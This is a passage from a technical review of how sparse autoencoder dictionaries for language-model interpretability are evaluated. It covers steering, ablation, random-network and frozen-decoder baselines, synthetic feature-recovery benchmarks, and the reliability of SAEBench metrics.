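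Liu and colleagues found no gain from the filter on Gemma-2-2B. Choosing latents by their descriptions of both input and output did 23% better than no filter, averaged over different numbers of retained latents. The two studies used different models, judges, instructions and rules for choosing the steering strength, so the second doesn't refute the first. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) also improved on the output score in three models by selecting latents according to how they change the model's confidence in its tokens.

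Selecting latents by when they fire can miss useful ones that result from feature splitting. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) added lower-ranked latents that point in similar directions to the top-ranked ones. This raised steering success by up to 4.5 percentage points, though some gains were close to zero.

### The same latent in different contexts

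A steering test can also fail because of the prompt. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, show that a small push $v$ changes the total probability of a concept's tokens by approximately

$$\sigma_p(Jv)\;\cdot\;\sigma_p(r)\;\cdot\;\text{Corr}_p(r,\,Jv)$$

Here $J$ converts a change in the activation into changes in the token scores, and $r$ is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for all others. The standard deviations and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. The first factor measures how much the push changes the output, and the third measures whether it favours the concept's tokens.

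The second factor is $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$, where $P$ is the total probability of the concept's tokens, so it depends only on the concept and the prompt. It is 0.01 at $P = 0.0001$ and 0.4 at $P = 0.2$, so with the other factors equal, the same push has 40 times the effect at the higher probability. A negative third factor makes the push suppress the concept. Shafran and Geva tested this on linear probes and differences between average activations, not on SAE latents, but the formula holds for any direction.

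Hoang and colleagues ablated each SAE latent in up to 64 contexts and compared the resulting changes in the token scores. Among the latents from the city–country test with enough data, only 5 of 7,715 ReLU latents, 14 of 1,167 TopK latents and 6 of 1,750 Matryoshka latents had effects in one consistent direction. The study covers one layer of one model.

The model may use a latent even if the latent's effect is inconsistent. For example, a latent that helps copy a word from the prompt should promote different words on different prompts. When the effect varies like this, one test prompt is a poor guide to the latent's role, and the effect may not carry over to the matching latent in another training run.

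### What absorption hides from ablation

When researchers ablate only a concept's main latent, absorption makes the concept look less important than it is. In the earlier example, the child's latent had absorbed the parent feature $p$ on a fifth of the tokens where $p$ was present. Suppose later layers raise some token's score by 2 whenever $p$ is present. Ablating the parent's latent lowers that score by 2, but only where that latent fires. The average drop across tokens with $p$ is therefore 1.6, although the concept contributes 2 on each of them. If narrower latents had absorbed $p$ on four-fifths of those tokens, the average drop would be only 0.4.

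A gradient estimate of the ablation has the same gap, because it multiplies the gradient by the latent's strength, which is zero. Steering doesn't reveal the gap, since raising the parent's latent adds $p$ whether or not the latent was firing. So a latent can steer well even if it is an unreliable detector.

Ablating the child's latent causes the opposite mistake. It removes $p$ along with the child's own direction, so the general concept's effect is wrongly attributed to the narrow one.

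Ablating a group of latents can reduce the problem. Karvonen and colleagues typically zero 20 at a time in their ablation tests, which they consider stricter than steering. Changing a few latents may be enough to alter the model's behaviour, but zeroing removes a concept completely only if the group includes every latent that represents it. For "starts with S", the group might need to include a separate latent for each of many words. If labels are available, a researcher can also remove the linear probe's direction from the activation and compare the effect with that of ablating the latents. If removing the probe's direction has a much larger effect, that would suggest the chosen latents miss part of the concept.

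## Do the scores fall when the network or the dictionary is random?

A dictionary can do well on reconstruction, description, probing and editing tests for reasons unrelated to what was learned in training. Researchers check for this with a null model, a version of the experiment without the learning. A score that is evidence of learned structure should drop in the null model. If it doesn't, something else is producing it, such as the text, the network's architecture or the number of latents.

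*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict emotional situations, because it did not correct for the number of regions tested. The paper calls for similar checks on neural networks, but describes beating a random network as a weak test.

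Researchers can test whether a score depends on what the network learned by training a dictionary on a random network. To test whether it depends on what the dictionary learned, they can keep the trained network and fix part of the dictionary at random values.

### Dictionaries for untrained networks

Heap and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries with 32 active latents on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

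- the trained model
- the model at initialisation, before any training
- the model with all its weights redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer) and output matrix left in place
- a noise control, which is the trained model with a new random vector in place of the embedding each time a token occurs

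In the noise control, the network receives a different vector each time the word "cat" appears, so nothing in the activations corresponds consistently to the text. Descriptions of the control's latents should therefore fail.

They did fail, with fuzzing scores near chance. But in Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped. The trained and randomised networks were also generally closer to each other in explained variance than either was to the control. The gap in description scores was wider in the smallest models. Training the dictionaries on ten times as much data gave similar results in the two models where the researchers tried it.

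Loss recovered is no help here. A random network predicts so badly that its loss is very poor with or without the dictionary.

A high average description score is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned the concepts described. The dictionaries may still represent the random networks accurately, because these networks pass on information about their input even though they have learned nothing. Heap and colleagues do not claim that dictionaries for trained networks capture nothing more, and they found one clear difference between the latents for trained and random networks.

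### Latents tied to single tokens

For each latent, Heap and colleagues took its strongest examples and calculated the share $p_t$ of its total strength that fell on each token $t$. The token entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

The entropy of a latent's activation strength across tokens is 0 if the latent fires on only one token, and $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ if the strength is spread equally over four. In trained networks, the average entropy rose with depth. In randomised networks, it was generally lower and did not rise with depth.

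One latent from layer 20 of a randomised Pythia-6.9B fires on the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". It detects the string of letters these names share and nothing about their meaning.

The noise control also had high entropy, so high entropy alone isn't enough to call a latent abstract. High entropy together with a good description is more informative. In randomised networks, latents that fired on more varied tokens tended to have worse descriptions, but the trained network also had latents that fired on varied tokens and still matched their descriptions.

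Token entropy is only a rough measure of abstractness, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge. A latent that fires only on "the" in mathematical text has zero entropy, even though it depends on context. A latent that fires on several spellings of one word has higher entropy without being more abstract.

Bricken and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2023, when they shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model. The median automated score was higher for the random network than for the trained one, although Heap and colleagues cite this experiment as one in which automated scores distinguished the two. The random network had more latents that fired on a single token, and these are easy to describe. Among the other latents, those from the trained network scored higher, while those from the random network scored about as badly as polysemantic neurons.

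Human raters scored the trained network's latents higher than the shuffled network's. Part of that gap was built into the rating, which gave points for how well a latent's meaning fit the tokens it promoted. The shuffled network's latents got none of those points. Bricken and colleagues also tested this fit separately, by asking a language model to judge from a latent's description which tokens the latent would make more likely. The model's median accuracy was 74% for the trained network and 50%, which is chance, for the shuffled one. The dictionary is trained without any information from the later layers, so a match between when a latent fires and what it promotes must come from the network.

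One commenter made the same point about single-token latents in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum discussion of the first version of Heap and colleagues' paper. The discussion also quotes Leo Gao, who developed the TopK dictionaries for GPT-4. Gao blamed the evaluation methods and bet that latents from random networks would prove "qualitatively much worse". The entropy results support this view and confirm that the usual average scores do not reflect the difference.

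### Why random networks have describable latents

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the input is already a sparse sum of features, and random layers preserve this structure. If an embedding is $x = Dz$, where $z$ has few nonzero entries, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The directions have changed from $D$ to $WD$, but the sparse code $z$ is the same, so a dictionary trained on $Wx$ could have latents that fire on the same tokens as before.

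The other explanation is that random layers make activations sparser. To test this, the researchers passed artificial data and word vectors through a small random network with one hidden layer. Dictionaries could represent the network's outputs fairly sparsely even when the inputs were Gaussian noise. For word vectors, the trade-off between sparsity and explained variance was better for the network's outputs than for the original vectors.

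Both effects could help with reconstruction. The description scores fit the first explanation better, because a description has to match the text, and sparsity created by random layers need not correspond to anything in the text. The noise control supports this, since the scores fell to chance once tokens no longer had consistent embeddings. The residual stream also carries each token's embedding through all the layers, which probably keeps single-token latents easy to find even deep in a random network. Heap and colleagues do not settle which explanation matters more.

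Earlier work on chess-playing networks found that dictionaries extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because its concepts are rare, while useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be. A more important difference may be that a knight fork depends on the positions of several pieces, so a network has to compute it from many moves and can't just pass on the current token.

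### Freezing part of the dictionary

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and restricted what the dictionary could learn. They used three baselines:

- Frozen decoder: the decoder directions stay at random values, and the encoder trains normally.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder directions stay at random values, and the firing thresholds and decoder train.
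- Soft-frozen decoder: each decoder direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The encoder trains normally.

They trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 on Llama-3-8B, using 500 million tokens each. The table shows results for BatchTopK dictionaries with an L0 of 160. Each cell gives the value for layer 12 of Gemma, then layer 16 of Llama.

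| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85, 0.81 | 0.72, 0.77 | 0.72, 0.53 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79, 0.70 | 0.66, 0.75 | 0.73, 0.52 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57, 0.43 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.55, 0.49 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48, 0.42 | 0.64, 0.71 | 0.64, 0.49 |

The fourth score, autointerpretation, averaged 0.90 on Gemma for the fully trained BatchTopK dictionary and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

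The paper's abstract reports that the baselines match trained dictionaries in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). No single baseline does this well on all three. The editing score comes from the soft-frozen decoder, and the interpretability score apparently does too, but the probing score comes from the fully frozen decoder. Explained variance falls substantially when the decoder is fully frozen, for example from 0.85 to 0.58 for JumpReLU dictionaries on Gemma.

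Even the fully frozen decoder in this table is not entirely random. Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations, so these directions tend to lie closer to those in which activations vary most. When they drew the directions uniformly instead, the explained variance of the BatchTopK dictionary on Gemma fell further, to 0.43.

### How random is a soft-frozen decoder?

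A cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves a lot of room for learning. If $r$ is a latent's random starting direction, its final direction can be

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $r$. Both have length one, and so does $d$, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Training chooses $u$ freely. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in size. A feature will therefore be almost at right angles to $r$, and training can give $d$ a similarity of about 0.6 with it.

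Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any of the 73,728 latents could exactly match an arbitrary feature is below $10^{-315}$. But every latent could reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any feature.

They also tightened the limit on how far directions could move. The last row below shows the frozen decoder with uniformly random directions. All results are for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma.

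| Minimum similarity to the start | Maximum length of the learned part | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fully trained) | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

The editing score falls by only 0.04 when the learned part shrinks from 1 to 0.31, but by another 0.12 when the learned part disappears. Explained variance also falls most at that last step. Random directions therefore do worse than learned ones, but a small learned part is evidently enough for a good editing score, so the score is a poor test of whether a direction is accurate.

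Korznikov and colleagues chose this baseline because they suspected that dictionaries get most of their performance from small adjustments to random directions. After 10% of training in one JumpReLU run, explained variance was 0.82, compared with a final value of 0.86, and the decoder directions still had similarities of around 0.8 with their starting values. This fits their suspicion, although a similarity of 0.8 means the learned part of each direction has length 0.6, which is not a small adjustment.

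### Which baseline fits which score?

In the table above, freezing the decoder barely changes probing scores, and freezing it fully improves them slightly. Probes use only the latents' activation strengths, which the encoder computes and the decoder affects only through training. Description scores also depend on when latents fire, so the frozen encoder is the more relevant baseline for both probing and description scores.

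Trained dictionaries do outperform that baseline in probing. On Gemma, the trained dictionary's accuracy of 0.72 should be compared with the frozen encoder's 0.64 rather than the 0.5 expected from guessing, because almost two-thirds of the gain over guessing requires no learned encoder directions. On Llama, that share is about 80%. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since among tens of thousands of random latents, some will correlate with almost any label.

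On RAVEL, the editing test, a score of about 0.5 is no evidence of separation, and the fully trained dictionary reaches only 0.53 on Llama and 0.51 on layer 19 of Gemma. The baselines can hardly score much lower. The trained dictionary scores high enough for a large gap to show only on layer 12 of Gemma, where the fully frozen decoder does much worse.

Across all settings, with three seeds each, the trained dictionary was significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 of 30 and on editing in 20 of 30. With so few seeds, a non-significant result is weak evidence that two dictionaries are equally good.

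The February 2026 preprint of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. The paper's ICML 2026 abstract concludes only that current metrics cannot certify that a dictionary has learned meaningful features. The frozen baselines support this narrower conclusion much better than the preprint's.

### A measure that does detect training

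Some properties of a dictionary do change when the network is random. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, study how much latents interfere when a linear readout tries to recover each one's strength. For a decoder with $M$ directions in $n$ dimensions, they compute the leverage of each latent:

$$h_i = d_i^\top \big(W_{\text{dec}} W_{\text{dec}}^\top\big)^{-1} d_i$$

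Leverage lies between 0 and 1, and is low when other latents largely cover the same direction. The leverages always add up to $n$. The interference under the best linear readout, relative to the minimum possible for a dictionary of that shape, is

$$R = \frac{n}{M(M-n)}\Big(\sum_i \frac{1}{h_i} - M\Big)$$

$R$ is 1 when all leverages are equal. With four latents in two dimensions, leverages of 0.5 each give $R = 1$, while leverages of 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 give about 1.19.

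Random directions had an $R$ of 1.0000–1.0005. The researchers then trained dictionaries by the same recipe on a trained language model and on a randomly initialised copy. In all ten layers they compared, the random copy's dictionary had an $R$ close to the minimum, at 1.0038–1.0065, while the trained model's dictionary had more interference. Since the recipe was the same, the difference must come from what the network learned.

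But a higher $R$ means more interference, so it is not a sign of better latents. The measure also needs a matched comparison. Values of $R$ for published dictionaries and similar matrices from other models ranged from 1.0055 to 1.2018, so the lowest overlap with those of the dictionaries for random networks.

It can be hard to match a random encoder fairly to a trained one. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compares two encoders of the same width, 131,072 latents, one trained and one random. Their average numbers of active latents were close, about 123 and 128. But the random encoder's median was only 50, and 11% of its latents never fired on the sample used to set its threshold. A difference in scores could therefore reflect how evenly the latents fire as well as what the trained encoder learned.

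## Do dictionaries recover features that are known in advance?

The most direct test of a dictionary is to compare its latents with a list of the true features. Nobody has such a list for a language model, so researchers use systems whose features they can compute or build in. Some train small networks on board games or formal languages. Others make artificial activations by adding up directions they chose.

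### Two ways to score recovery

A latent can have the right direction without firing on the right inputs, and vice versa. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso score the two separately. To score directions, they pair latents one to one with the true features, the same way latents are paired across training runs, and average the similarity of the pairs. This average is called the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). To score detection, they match each latent to the true feature with the most similar direction and compute an F1 score for how well the latent's firing predicts that the feature is present.

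Suppose a feature A is present on 100 of 1,000 samples, and all features are at right angles:

| Latent | Decoder direction | Similarity to A | Fires on | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 1 | 20 of the 100 samples with A | 0.33 |
| Second | 0.6 of A plus 0.1 of each of 64 other features | 0.6 | All 100 samples with A | 1 |

Absorption could produce the first latent and hedging the second. The first would steer the model cleanly but fail to detect most cases of A. The second detects A perfectly, but steering with it would also add 64 unrelated features.

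Neither score penalises missing features when the dictionary is too narrow. With 4,096 latents and 16,384 features, a dictionary could score 1 on both while missing three-quarters of the features.

### Chess and Othello

In a board game, a program can work out from the moves which piece is on which square. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used two small transformers, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random Othello games. The networks' only input is lists of moves, but the chess network predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and linear probes can recover the board from the activations of both networks.

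The researchers listed 768 properties for chess (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares) and 128 for Othello. They trained more than 500 dictionaries for each game and scored them in two ways:

- Coverage: for each property, they find the latent that detects it best, and average these F1 scores over all properties.
- Board reconstruction: they use 1,000 games to find every latent that detects a property with at least 95% precision. On 1,000 other games, they predict the property whenever any of its latents fires, and compute the F1 score for the whole board.

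The best results were:

| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary for a random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Dictionary for the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Several incomplete latents can together reconstruct a board. If four latents each fire on a different quarter of the positions with a knight on f3, each has an F1 score of 0.4, but together they detect the knight perfectly. The dictionaries therefore capture most of the information about the board, but seldom with one latent per property.

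Both scores fell sharply for random networks, whereas average description scores often do not. Both were also better for dictionaries of 8,192 latents than for those of 4,096, a difference that L0 and loss recovered had not shown.

But the properties are facts about the game, and the network may represent them differently. Karvonen and colleagues found that latents usually track "my" pieces and "the opponent's" instead of white and black, so they used only activations from just before White's moves. A similar but unnoticed mismatch would lower a dictionary's score even if the dictionary had found the network's real features.

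Board positions are also a poor fit for sparse codes. Late in an Othello game, about 60 squares hold discs, so one latent per disc would require about 60 active latents. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that dictionary features in an Othello network were far denser than those in language models. In the network's late MLP layers, L0 was close to 128, the activation's dimension. Low coverage on board games may therefore overstate the problem in language models.

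### Formal languages

The grammar of a formal language specifies what a network must track to write valid strings. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on matched brackets, arithmetic expressions with the operator written first, and a simple fragment of English. In the arithmetic language, a counter gives the number of expressions still needed. It starts at 1, and a symbol that takes $n$ arguments changes it by $n - 1$. After "+ × 2 3", for example, the counter has taken the values 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, so one more expression completes the string.

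The researchers found a latent that fires when exactly one more expression is needed, with a correlation of 0.97. In the English fragment, the correlation was 0.985 for an adjective latent and 0.999 for an adverb latent. But when they fixed the counter latent at zero, its maximum or minus its maximum, the network still wrote the correct number of expressions in every example they report. Changing the adjective latent also had essentially no effect.

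The counter result clearly shows a latent that matches a known variable but doesn't control it. The adjective result is weaker evidence, because that dictionary allowed 128 latents to be active for a 128-dimensional activation. With so little sparsity, many other latents could carry the same information.

Small changes in training also had large effects. When the researchers spliced in TopK dictionaries trained on the English fragment, the network still wrote valid strings 92% of the time on average. This fell to 0.4% when they normalised the inputs and reconstructions, and was 0.3% for L1 dictionaries without normalisation. Menon and colleagues then added a loss term that rewards latents with predictable effects. The new latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs did change the output as expected, although strong changes made the text ungrammatical.

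*Projecting Assumptions* (2025) repeated the English test and found that different parts of speech take up different numbers of dimensions. A TopK dictionary therefore needs a different $k$ for each. Every design tested except SpaDE had latents that fired together across different parts of speech.

### SynthSAEBench

With artificial activations, researchers know every direction and exactly when each feature is present. SynthSAEBench, the benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and makes each activation in four steps:

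1. It draws which features are present, with some correlation between them. The most common has a probability of 0.4 and the rarest 0.0005.
2. It applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, arranged in 128 trees. A child can be present only with its parent, and only one child of each parent can be present at a time.
3. It draws a strength for each feature that is present. A child tends to be stronger when its parent is.
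4. It adds up the directions in proportion to their strengths, plus a constant vector.

About 34 features are present on average. The recommended dictionary has only 4,096 latents, which is fewer than the number of features, because the same is probably true of dictionaries for language models. Some hedging is therefore unavoidable.

These are the Chanin and Garriga-Alonso results at an L0 of 25, which is about the average number of the 4,096 most common features present at once:

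| Dictionary | F1 | MCC | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.779 |
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.792 |
| JumpReLU | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.795 |
| ReLU with L1 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.765 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.835 |

Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, even though their reconstruction was the second worst, after the L1 dictionary's. The choice of L0 affected feature detection, measured by F1, much more than the match in feature directions, measured by MCC. At an L0 of 20, the F1 scores of BatchTopK and JumpReLU rose to 0.82, while their MCC hardly changed. Making feature strengths more variable raised MCC but lowered F1, because weak firings became hard to distinguish from interference.

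Linear probes trained on the 4,096 most common features had a mean F1 of 0.97, so the activations contain enough information to detect these features much better than any of the dictionaries did. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because the researchers chose each probe's threshold to maximise F1 but counted a latent as firing at any strength above zero.

The gap has since closed on this benchmark. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, one of the benchmark's developers describes how Claude Opus 4.6 ran experiments on it with occasional guidance. Claude raised the F1 score from 0.88 to 0.97, partly with an encoder that refines its choice of latents over a few steps. MCC rose only from 0.78 to 0.84. Even a decoder trained with the true feature strengths reached an MCC of only about 0.87, so with 4,096 latents, the learned directions still mix features even when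 detection is nearly perfect.

### Better reconstruction from chance overlaps

A Matching Pursuit SAE replaces the encoder with a step-by-step search that chooses each latent to fit the part of the input the earlier latents left unexplained. Each choice reduces the reconstruction error, whether or not the latent's feature is present. In the table above, this SAE had the best reconstruction and the worst detection.

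To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso placed the same features in spaces of 256 to 1,536 dimensions, where fewer dimensions mean more overlap between features. More overlap lowered the explained variance for the other designs but raised it for Matching Pursuit, even though Matching Pursuit's MCC and F1 fell. Its search evidently learned to reduce the error by using accidental overlaps between directions.

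Claude's encoder had a similar weakness. With more than three refinement steps, it explained more variance but tracked the true features less well. A stronger encoder can help, but reconstruction alone would not show when it has started to overfit.

### Many features in few dimensions

Korznikov and colleagues report much worse recovery on synthetic data in the paper that introduced the frozen baselines. They gave 3,200 independent features random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features present in each input. Each dictionary had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. For each feature, they found the latent with the most similar decoder direction.

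In one version, where every feature was equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features.

In the other version, the most common features appeared on about 6% of samples and the rarest on about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

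These percentages give rare features the same weight as common ones. If the recovered features are the most common ones, the 7–9% account for about 50–60% of all feature occurrences, and TopK's 43% account for about 99%. TopK's result looks much better by that measure, but a dictionary meant to find rare concepts would still have failed.

### Why the two studies disagree

The features in the second study are much more crowded than those in SynthSAEBench. The average cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour is about 0.15 in SynthSAEBench, compared with about 0.36 for 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. Reading along one feature's direction also picks up more interference from the other features present. For features of similar strength, this interference is typically about $\sqrt{20/100} \approx 0.45$ of a feature's strength, compared with $\sqrt{34/768} \approx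 0.21$ in SynthSAEBench.

The scores also count different things. SynthSAEBench averages over the latents, so it ignores most of the features that a narrow dictionary misses, whereas Korznikov and colleagues count every feature. By their method, a perfect dictionary of 4,096 latents would recover only 25% of the features in SynthSAEBench.

The difference in rankings is harder to explain. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK, so its lead does not contradict their results. A nested dictionary like Matryoshka should do better when the features form a hierarchy, and the features in the other experiment are independent. But Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, and Matryoshka still came last. With 20 active latents, its average similarity was 0.31, compared with 0.64 for TopK.

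The data can't explain that result, so the cause must be the training or the scoring. Korznikov and colleagues kept the settings from their own experiment, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had trained their Matryoshka SAEs with an auxiliary loss that revives dead latents separately in each prefix. The dictionaries probably also differed in width. If the average is over all 16,384 features, a dictionary of 4,096 latents could hardly score above 0.4, since most features would have no corresponding latent.

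Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did well because its strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. They later call its lead an artefact of the simplified data, because TopK did not clearly outperform its frozen baselines on Gemma-2-2B. This reason is not convincing, because the tests on Gemma can't measure recovery and TopK kept its lead on the more structured data of SynthSAEBench.

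### From artificial features to language models

A dictionary may fail on a language model because the model's concepts aren't linear directions. This can't explain failures on SynthSAEBench, where the features are linear and sparse by design. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is in SAE designs and their training, not in the linear representation hypothesis. Their results show that SAEs would have problems even if the hypothesis were true, but they don't show that it is true of language models. If it is false there, that could be a second source of failure.

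They also describe the benchmark as a lower bound, meaning that a design that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real model. This holds only if the artificial task is no harder than the real one. They estimate that the benchmark's features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, but acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of features or how much correlation and hierarchy they should have.

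The assumption is less plausible for the 100-dimensional experiment. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only be harder. Adding correlations probably would make the task harder, but adding dimensions would make it easier. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, it would take more than $10^{60}$ random directions to crowd features as closely as in the experiment.

A failure can also come from one training recipe rather than the method as a whole. TopK recovered nearly every feature on the same data where BatchTopK recovered almost none, and Claude closed most of the F1 gap on SynthSAEBench within a couple of days. The most robust failures are those that have a known cause and also appear in language models, such as absorption and hedging.

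SynthSAEBench reproduces several patterns seen in language models. For example, Matryoshka SAEs detect concepts best even though they reconstruct worse. This makes the benchmark useful for trying out designs, but its designers knew these patterns when they built it, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* also uses synthetic data, to check the metrics applied to real models.

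An improvement on artificial data may not help on language models. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* reports that Claude's new encoder seemed to break on language models at one setting, and that its effect at weaker settings was hard to distinguish from noise. The author suspects that Claude partly fitted its changes to the one set of artificial features it used, and plans to test the changes on other sets with different properties.

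## Do benchmark scores predict whether a dictionary is useful?

Artificial data can't settle whether a dictionary helps with real text, so researchers have also built tests around tasks that someone might want a dictionary for. Karvonen and colleagues combined several of these with older measures in SAEBench, which has become the standard suite. It has eight evaluations:

| Evaluation | What a high score requires |
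|---|---|
| Loss recovered | The model still predicts text well from the reconstruction |
| Autointerpretation | Short descriptions predict when latents fire |
| Sparse probing | One or a few latents detect a labelled concept |
| Absorption | Latents for general concepts have no gaps |
| RAVEL | Latents can change one fact without changing related ones |
| Unlearning | Suppressing latents removes knowledge of dangerous biology and little else |
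| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Removing a few latents stops a classifier from relying on the wrong attribute |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Removing a class's latents harms detection of that class only |

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, covering seven designs, three widths and a wide range of L0. They trained every dictionary on the same data in the same order.

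SAEs with better reconstruction did not reliably score better on the other evaluations. Gated SAEs recovered more of the loss than p-annealing SAEs, a variant of the ReLU design, but had more absorption. ReLU SAEs had the worst reconstruction, yet with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 they were the best at detecting concepts with a single latent. Matryoshka SAEs had middling reconstruction but led on five of the eight evaluations (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP) at an L0 of roughly 40–200.

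Wider dictionaries recovered more of the loss and had better descriptions, but most designs scored worse on absorption and SCR as they got wider. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting is the cause, because removing a fixed number of latents removes less of a concept when it is spread over many of them. Only Matryoshka SAEs generally improved on SCR with width.

### How SCR and TPP work

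SCR automates the experiment in *Sparse Feature Circuits* in which a person picked out the latents that made a classifier of professions depend on gender:

1. The researchers train a linear classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it relies on gender as well as profession.
2. They train another probe to detect gender and select the latents that contribute most to it. The main results use 20 latents.
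3. They set those latents to zero and test the original classifier on a balanced set, in which both professions include men and women.
4. They divide the improvement by the largest improvement they could expect:

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

$A_{\text{biased}}$ is the classifier's accuracy before ablation, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on profession. If ablation raises the classifier's accuracy from 0.65 to 0.77 and the probe's is 0.95, the score is $0.12/0.30 = 0.4$.

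TPP needs no correlated labels, so it works with any set of text categories:

1. The researchers train one probe per class, for example for accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers.
2. For each class $i$, they select the latents that contribute most to its probe.
3. They set those latents to zero and measure the accuracy $A_{i,j}$ of every class's probe $j$.
4. They subtract the average damage to the other probes from the average damage to the intended one:

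$$\text{TPP} = \underset{i=j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) \;-\; \underset{i\neq j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

$A_j$ is the probe's accuracy before ablation. If ablating the dentist latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 25 percentage points and the other probes' accuracy by 2 points on average, those latents contribute 0.23 to the score.

### Does the same dictionary get the same score twice?

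In May 2026, David Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, audited its general measures of quality in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* The audit also covers a newer version of sparse probing. The original uses five datasets, while the newer one uses 113 that Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*

Chanin first scored one public dictionary for Gemma-2-2B five times, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. Five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, so two dictionaries' scores must differ by about $2.78 \times s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$ to be significant at the 95% level.

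| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with 5 latents, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Probing with 1 latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Autointerpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

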